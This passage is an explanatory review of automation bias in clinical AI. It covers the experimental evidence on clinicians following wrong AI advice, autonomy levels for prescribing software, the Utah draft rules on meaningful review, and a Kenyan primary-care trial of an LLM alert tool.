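# Clinicians' over-trust in AI advice, and whether clinical AI should stay advisory

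## What it means for a clinical AI to advise or to act

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems warn of drug interactions or print a reading under an electrocardiogram. Newer ones mark suspected tumours on scans, or propose a diagnosis using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Most of this software is advisory, meaning that its recommendation has no effect until a clinician decides on the case. A few systems now act within set limits without a clinician approving each case.

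A hospital error described in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* shows how a clinician's check can fail. A prescriber ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name, in the order system, and the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed that drug on its screen. The nurse who fetched the dose noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, which had the correct order, but assumed the screen was right. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

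The cabinet contained no AI, but an AI recommendation reaches a clinician in much the same form, as a line on a screen that is usually right and that competes with other evidence. The nurse had everything needed to catch the error and still missed it, so a clinician might also miss a wrong AI recommendation. Even though a human lapse harmed the patient, there is some reason to ask whether such decisions should pass through a clinician at all, because a check that catches little still takes time and still reassures everyone who relies on it.

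### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. It leads to over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. A nurse who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked.

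Clinicians also show under-reliance, which is rejecting or neglecting correct advice. For example, a doctor might close a correct drug interaction warning without reading it. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), calls these "errors of dismissal" and notes that clinicians routinely ignore or disable alarms. An override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, may therefore be a mistake or a correct rejection of wrong advice, so a count of overrides means little until someone has established which advice was right.

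Complacency is closely related to automation bias. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system, and warns that it increases as the system becomes more reliable. A reviewer who sees an error once in a thousand cases has little reason to expect one in any given case.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers calculated routes and diagnosed faults as well as flying the aircraft, and researchers at NASA and the University of Illinois began to study how this affected the people monitoring them. The term was already in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), although Goddard credits it to a 1999 paper. In *Automation bias*, a later study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both kinds of error to pilots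 who relied on automated cues instead of watchfully searching for information themselves.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that separated this effect from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

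Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against about 84 for the unaided group, even though the aid produced errors that unaided people hardly ever made. In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

Medicine took up the subject later and more slowly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the first systematic review with a focus on healthcare, *Automation bias*, in 2011. They retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Trust in the system, confidence in one's own judgement, experience of the task, workload and time pressure all affected how far people relied on automated advice. Goddard's thesis, which contains the review, reports that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. It also reports that in the four studies that tracked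 changes of mind, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases.

Those figures are less reliable than they look. Few of the healthcare studies stated how often the system was right, and a rate of harmful switching means something different for a system that errs in one case in fifty than for one that errs in one in three. Most of the studies also set out to measure something else and found over-reliance incidentally. But over-reliance also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

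### Reading the numbers

A diagnostic system's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial of an eye-screening system for people with diabetes that reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If such a system screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the eye disease, it would flag about 87 of those 100 and miss 13. It would also flag about 84 of the 900 people without the disease, so roughly half of its 171 flags would be false. A clinician would make about 84 commission errors by accepting every flag, and about 13 omission errors by never checking the people the system cleared.

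Sensitivity and specificity describe the software alone. To study how clinicians use its output, researchers often use vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing vignettes each. The doctors chose a drug, saw the computer's advice, which was wrong in 30% of cases, and could then change their answer. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The advice led doctors to change a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%, which is equivalent to about one in six of the cases with wrong advice.

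With vignettes, the researcher knows the right answer and controls how often the advice is wrong, which is nearly impossible on a ward. But vignettes are less realistic, because no patient suffers if the doctor is careless. Goddard's simulated system also gave bad advice more often than a real one normally would.

### Five levels, from information to action

The doctors in Goddard's study made the final decision on every prescription, whereas the eye-screening system worked without a specialist rereading the images at the point of care. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) sets out five levels, from software that only informs to software that manages care by itself. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises it for this particular patient.

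Renewing a prescription for a blood-pressure drug, for example, is less routine than it sounds. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), a renewal may require someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue, whether side effects have appeared, and whether a newly added drug interacts with the old one.

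| Level | What the software does | Who decides | Who executes | When a human looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the dose, the last blood test and the guideline | The clinician | The clinician | Throughout |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends renewing, changing or stopping the drug | The clinician | The clinician, who writes the prescription | After the recommendation and before writing |
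| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a complete prescription, ready to send | The clinician, who approves this prescription | The software, once it has the approval | Just before the prescription goes out |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Checks the patient against limits fixed in advance and renews if the case falls inside them | The software, within limits that people set | The software | Afterwards, on all cases or a sample; beforehand only if the software refers the case |
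| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment over months, ordering tests and adjusting doses | The software, which also adapts its plan | The software | At intervals, or when a result triggers an alarm |

Suppose the patient's yearly kidney test is overdue and the software doesn't account for this. At A0 the screen shows the date of the last test, and the clinician has to read it to decide. At A1 the clinician sees the word "renew" but must still write the prescription, and so has a second chance to notice the overdue test. At A2 the clinician no longer writes the prescription and can approve it with one click. At A3 the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the error is found only if a reviewer happens to check the case or the patient falls ill. At A4 the software might go on to adjust the dose without the missing result, so one oversight would affect several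 decisions.

The level applies to a task and an action in a given workflow, not to a product. The same assistant could work at A1 for dose changes and at A3 for renewals. A prescribing pilot in Utah operates at roughly A3. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

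### Why the dispute is about A2 and A3

The step from A1 to A2 lets the software, rather than the clinician, draft an action that is ready to run, but Liu and Liu require each action to wait for "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization". A3 removes that requirement, so it is the first level at which a patient can receive treatment that no clinician has considered for that patient at that time.

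Others draw the line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition at the move from advice to delegated execution. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a similar line in a draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November 2026. Under the draft, an "assistive" system may take no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision. Systems that act before a clinician's review could run in the state only under a temporary agreement with regulators.

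Jia et al. (2025) propose in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that AI should act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support a clinician on the rest. They expect this division to outperform existing forms of teamwork and possibly save clinicians' time. Public Citizen rejects autonomous AI for prescription renewals because it does not consider renewal a low-risk administrative exercise. The American Medical Association's framework for AI agents, which Bruce (2026) summarises in *AMA*, requires these systems to earn clinical authority through evidence.

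Much of this disagreement depends on how many errors clinicians prevent by looking at each case, which can be measured. A3 gives up a strong safeguard if they prevent most errors, but mainly a delay if they prevent very few, in which case A2 was never as safe as it seemed.

There are good reasons to doubt the signature at A2. A doctor who works through 120 drafted renewals in half an hour has fifteen seconds for each. Accepting a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means opening the record and doing the work that the software was bought to save. Telling people to check does not solve the problem. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, students told that they must verify every instruction followed about as many wrong ones as students told only that they could. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of the field, recommends placing human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible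 actions, rather than adding it at the end as a "nominal final review".

The Utah draft tries to put this into law. Meaningful review, as Nonalgorithmic reports the text, requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft then names five practices that do not count:

- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest;
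- checking after the output has reached the patient;
- a purely formal check, for instance that the software ran or that nobody left a field blank;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by someone whose workload, schedule or access to information rules out a proper judgement of the case.

The first two describe ordinary supervision at A3. The last describes A2 in a busy clinic. The draft classes a system that prescribes "without meaningful review" as autonomous, so a hospital's system may count as autonomous under the law if its doctors get only fifteen seconds to review each prescription, even though they sign every one.

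*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review stays meaningful as autonomy grows. A system's autonomy level does not show how much human attention a patient gets. At A2, reviewing ten renewals for fifteen seconds each takes two and a half minutes in total. If physicians at A3 spend five minutes on one renewal in ten, the total is twice as long, but the patient may already have taken the drug by then, and the other nine patients get no review.

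## How wrong AI advice changes clinicians' decisions

How many errors a clinician's check prevents depends on what the clinician does when the AI is wrong. Researchers usually study this as Goddard did, by planting errors in the advice and counting how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

For several years the most striking figures came from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

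Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggested the right grade. When it suggested the wrong one, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, an error that in practice can lead to more tests for a healthy woman.

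The fall of 60 points overstates the harm. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists who worked without AI. Right suggestions presumably raised the scores and wrong ones lowered them, so the unaided score is probably between 20% and 80%. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the grades. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists follow wrong advice, but a poor guide to how often they would do so in a screening clinic.

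### Physicians with training in AI

Two years later, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reported a randomised trial that used advice from a real LLM. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources.

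Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

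Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

The registration measures automation bias as the difference in accuracy between the two groups. This difference combines two effects, because on three vignettes the second group received wrong advice and also missed the correct advice that the first group received. If physicians without an LLM would have scored 79%, about half of the unadjusted gap would come from missing the correct advice and the other half from harm caused by the planted errors. If they would have scored 73%, the planted errors caused no harm, and the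 gap came from missing the correct advice. The trial had no third group working unaided, so its results cannot show how much of the gap was harm.

In another respect, the headline figure may be too low. It averages over six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors could not have misled the rest. However, physicians can more easily notice that an assistant is unreliable when it is wrong in half of its cases than when it errs once a month, and a physician who catches one mistake may start to distrust the sound recommendations too.

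All 44 physicians had taken the training course. As Sánchez points out, the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

### Wrong advice from a machine and from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague will also do worse than one who hears the right diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi's trial can't rule this out, because all its recommendations came from ChatGPT.

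Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Participants were also told that the source had a record on a par with experts in the field. Each participant got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

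Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Whatever the label, radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but this did not affect how much they relied on it.

About 28% of the radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice, and about 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Some of those who accepted both had high overall scores, so doctors who do well on ordinary cases will not necessarily catch a wrong recommendation.

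These accuracy figures measure agreement with the advice more than diagnostic skill, because a physician who rejected wrong advice scored a point even if the alternative diagnosis was also wrong. The experiment also had no group without advice, so its accuracy gaps combine the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice, as Qazi's does. The difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but a modest real difference remains possible.

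Even so, the results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the narrow point. If advice labelled as a radiologist's misleads doctors about as much as advice labelled as an AI's, then teaching them to distrust machines would miss much of the cause. But Gaube and colleagues changed only the label, and in a hospital the two kinds of advice differ in other ways. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* explains that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and then discuss it together. Software can show doctors a conclusion on every case before they have looked at anything, and it may be harder to question.

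### Counting correct judgements that turn wrong

Researchers can separate the harm wrong advice causes from the help it fails to give by recording what each clinician decides without advice. They then count as harm each correct first judgement that becomes wrong after wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed this count in their review, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pathology.

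In one study, 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's errors were genuine. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast-cancer images, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the study images, which came from several collections. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a tissue sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

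The table sets their counts beside those from Goddard's prescribing study.

| Change after the advice | Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | General practitioners (Goddard) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, after wrong advice | 38 of 560 decisions, or 6.8% | 5.2% of decisions |
| Wrong to right, after right advice | 29 of 560 decisions, or 5.2% | 13.1% of decisions |
| Balance | 1.6 points lost | 7.9 points gained |

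The two groups gave up correct answers at similar rates, but with the advice the general practitioners gained many more correct answers than they lost, while the pathology experts lost slightly more than they gained. Judging whether advice is worth having therefore requires comparing the harmful changes with the helpful ones. The result also depends on what is measured. With the AI, the experts' estimates came closer to the true percentage on average, and their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had no time limit. Some of that improvement probably came in images far from the 25% threshold, where it changed no decision.

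The 6.8% is also a share of all 560 decisions, including those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. A more useful measure is how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement when the advice is wrong. This is the number of harmful changes divided by the number of cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. If 140 of the 560 decisions were such cases, for example, the same 38 changes would give a rate of 27%.

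Chance may account for some of the 38. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different numbers, so an estimate near 25% can cross that threshold without any influence from an AI. A control group that made both estimates unaided would show how often this happens.

### Whether the clinician has a judgement to defend

Doctors who have already reached a view can compare it with the AI's advice, but those who have not may start from the advice, even if it is wrong, and look for reasons to agree. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. Gaube and colleagues suspect that this happened to their participants, who saw the advice together with the X-ray.

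Researchers can express the pull of advice as a number. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% tumour cells, the AI's is 40%, and the final answer is 30%. The pathologist moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 0.5. In the pathology experiment, a closely related measure averaged 0.51. In a statistical model predicting the final answer, the experts' earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44.

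Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats moving about halfway towards advice (a weight of about 0.5) as generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant, and they note that people typically move only about 30% of the way. But their experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was further from the truth than their own, though they moved less in those cases. In the example above, if the true figure is 18%, the pathologist has moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side without adopting the AI's number. The laboratory might then sequence a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

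Experienced clinicians seem to rely more on their own judgement. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by about 0.18 from the least to the most experienced experts. Reliance was also slightly lower when experts were more confident in their unaided estimate. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades more often than their juniors, but they still graded more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

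But seniority is an unreliable safeguard. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate, yet neither experience nor any other factor they measured significantly predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that experienced people may neglect correct advice. Confidence is even harder to interpret. The experts in Rosbach's study felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt most confident while using it relied on it most.

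### Which evidence the clinician examines

AI advice can change where a clinician looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers of screening mammograms interpreted cases without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious areas and scored each one. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

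Working alone, the readers had a median sensitivity of 71% on those 14 cancers. With the AI, which left the cancers unmarked, it fell to 39%. These were omission errors. Because the same readers had first seen the cases unaided, the fall measures the harm from wrong advice, separate from the absence of help that correct advice would have given. The 2023 mammography experiment lacked this kind of baseline. However, this study is small, and the researchers deliberately filled the set with cases that the AI got wrong.

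The cameras showed that readers using AI fixed their gaze on these images 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it, and that each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain why detections fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided that an area without an outline was probably harmless.

Wrong outlines on healthy tissue did less damage, and the readers cleared more of those cases with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram as suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did when the AI outlined three areas on it with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, which would mean that the scores influenced them more than the outlines did.

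The most influential explanation for these lapses is limited attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey used it to explain both complacency and automation bias. When other tasks compete for people's attention, they give less of it to the automated task. The review found complacency where people had several things to do at once. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training did not remove it, which fits what happened to Qazi's trained physicians.

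By this account, doctors should be less likely to catch errors on a busy ward than in a quiet experiment. But competing tasks don't fully explain automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies that found it in people with only one task, and suggest that the difficulty of verifying the output may also contribute.

### What it costs to check

Some AI advice is easy to check. If software outlines a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. But checking an LLM's proposed diagnosis for a patient with fever, weight loss and a rash takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

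The chest X-rays give some support for this. Physicians' accuracy differed widely between right and wrong advice on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that doctors are known to overlook. To reject the wrong advice, a physician had to think of checking there. Another case was hard whether the advice was right or wrong, and physicians needed to use the viewer's contrast and magnification tools to get it right. Disagreeing also took more work in this experiment, because physicians could agree by giving one answer but had to supply another diagnosis if they disagreed.

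Clinicians accept wrong advice even when rejecting it takes a single click, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short vignettes each. Every vignette came with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants only had to accept or reject. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (about 16%).

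The participants' decisions were still right more often (66% of the time) than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice (48%) or rejected all of it (52%).

Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, the clinicians trusted the wrong ones less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on average on a seven-point scale. But this doubt was often too weak to make them reject the advice. Gaube and colleagues similarly found that physicians who relied on wrong advice felt less confident about the result. A hospital that finds healthy scepticism about AI in a staff survey therefore knows little about how staff will respond to a wrong recommendation.

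These figures warrant some caution because the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody verified their licences. One of the two sets of vignettes also had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changed the results only slightly, with participants accepting 52% of wrong recommendations and rejecting 13% of right ones.

Participants seemed to have more trouble telling good advice from bad when they found a vignette difficult. They trusted the AI less on these vignettes, but the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was also smaller. The gap was larger among participants with more than ten years of experience. The researchers regard both patterns as ideas for further study because the sample was small and they tested many combinations.

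Time pressure makes AI advice harder to check. The pathology experiment tested its effect by running a ten-second countdown while the experts made their estimates for half of the images. Their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They changed a right answer to a wrong one equally often in both conditions, 19 times in 280, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28 with the countdown.

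The experiment recorded so few harmful changes that it could easily have missed an effect of time pressure on how often they occurred. It also used a countdown on each image, whereas pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of specimens still to read. Research outside medicine is divided, and some experiments found that people relied less on automation when time was short. Overall, the evidence suggests that hurried clinicians rely somewhat more on AI advice and may end up further from the correct answer when it is wrong.

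Fluent wording might also make AI advice harder to check, because a confident, well-organised paragraph gives the reader no obvious place to start doubting. The NEJM Clinician summary of Qazi's trial uses the term "fluency trap". Sánchez found no study that had tested this idea directly, though it is plausible. Qazi and colleagues did not vary the style of the recommendations, and Gaube and colleagues kept the text the same under both labels. A proper test would present the same wrong diagnosis in confident and in hesitant language and compare how many clinicians accepted it.

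### Whether feedback arrives

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors become warier of wrong AI advice after seeing the results of following it. They ran two experiments with an invented disease and drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, half of whom a supposed AI had classified as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because patients in both groups responded identically.

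In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, and so withheld the drug from many people who would have benefited. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating for both groups was 50.

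In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they took it or not, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The doctors rated it 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for other patients.

The doctors' own choices help explain why the feedback failed. In the second experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven went untreated, and four or five of those recovered. To see that the drug was useless, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates, but because of the advice, the doctor had few untreated patients to compare with and had seen many apparent successes. In that experiment, doctors who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly.

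Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and probably assumed that the AI had been validated in some way. Physicians also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the doctors' early decisions, but less so of the ratings they gave after watching 60 patients. Doctors who know a disease well would have more grounds for suspicion, so the result applies best to new drugs and unfamiliar conditions.

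Feedback about the advice itself is easier to interpret than recovery rates, but it did not stop people from accepting wrong advice either. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants learned after every vignette whether the AI had been right, and won or lost ten points accordingly. The first four recommendations were correct. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. After seeing that the AI could be wrong, participants accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed. The later vignettes may have been more deceptive, but there is no sign that seeing repeated errors taught participants to catch the next one. Their trust in the AI declined over the session in one set of vignettes and held steady in the other.

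Clinicians rarely get feedback this quickly in practice. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI did not mark may find out a year or two later, or never, if the patient goes to another hospital. Sánchez makes the related point that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a system performs across a population.

Errors are also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a working system. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases in Gaube and colleagues' study, 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and about half of the cases in Qazi's and Choudhury's studies. Clinicians tend to become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, so they may well accept a larger share of the wrong recommendations from a system that rarely errs, while making far fewer errors in total. If a system is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and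 clinicians accept half of those recommendations, 150 patients are affected. If it is wrong in ten of the 1,000 and they accept nine, nine patients are affected. At a 1% error rate, each clinician would have to work through hundreds of cases for researchers to observe a handful of decisions about wrong advice.

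## Over-trust and ignored advice in routine care

Participants in the experiments had little to do except judge the advice. Clinicians in a busy clinic have already spoken to the patient, may have settled on a plan, and have other people waiting. Field studies suggest that they still accept some wrong advice but also ignore a great deal of good advice.

Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave 52 of these officers access to an LLM-based tool called AI Consult and left 51 without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients but randomised officers, because an officer who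 used the tool for one patient might apply what they learned from it to the next.

### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs automatically when an officer finishes typing in one of the main fields of the record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. It sends the record, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM made by OpenAI. The instructions sent with the record include Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

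A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell is an alert that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but can do so without changing the plan. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

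The main design problem was alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe early versions that showed red whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Another early fault was that acknowledging one alert triggered a check of the next field while it was still half-written, which produced another alert. Penda fixed this fault and made the tool more lenient about missing history. Every such change spares officers some interruptions but lets more gaps pass without a warning.

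### Fewer failures or more

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

The AI group did slightly worse on these raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 1.08. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups, and a value below 1 means lower odds with the AI. The adjusted odds ratio, however, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI.

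The two figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, where failure is common | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
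| Clinic Y, where failure is rare | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with the AI at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because more of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. Adjusting for officers would have reduced the influence of a few officers with unusually many failures. Either adjustment could have caused the reversal.

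The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on the statistical model and is still compatible with no effect. Michigan Public's article, republished from the US broadcaster NPR, reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures". That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio; the actual number of failures was higher with the tool. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and the result narrowly rules out a benefit that large but is compatible with a smaller one.

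Ratings of the officers' notes showed a clearer difference. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But specific decisions did not improve. Among feverish patients, officers with the tool handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases and those without it in 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the tool. The panel could grade only what officers had written, and the software let them copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so better note-taking may explain some of the improvement in ratings.

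### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. The panel rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, or about 92% in total. It was neutral on 40 and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

Of 1,000 cases, officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284.

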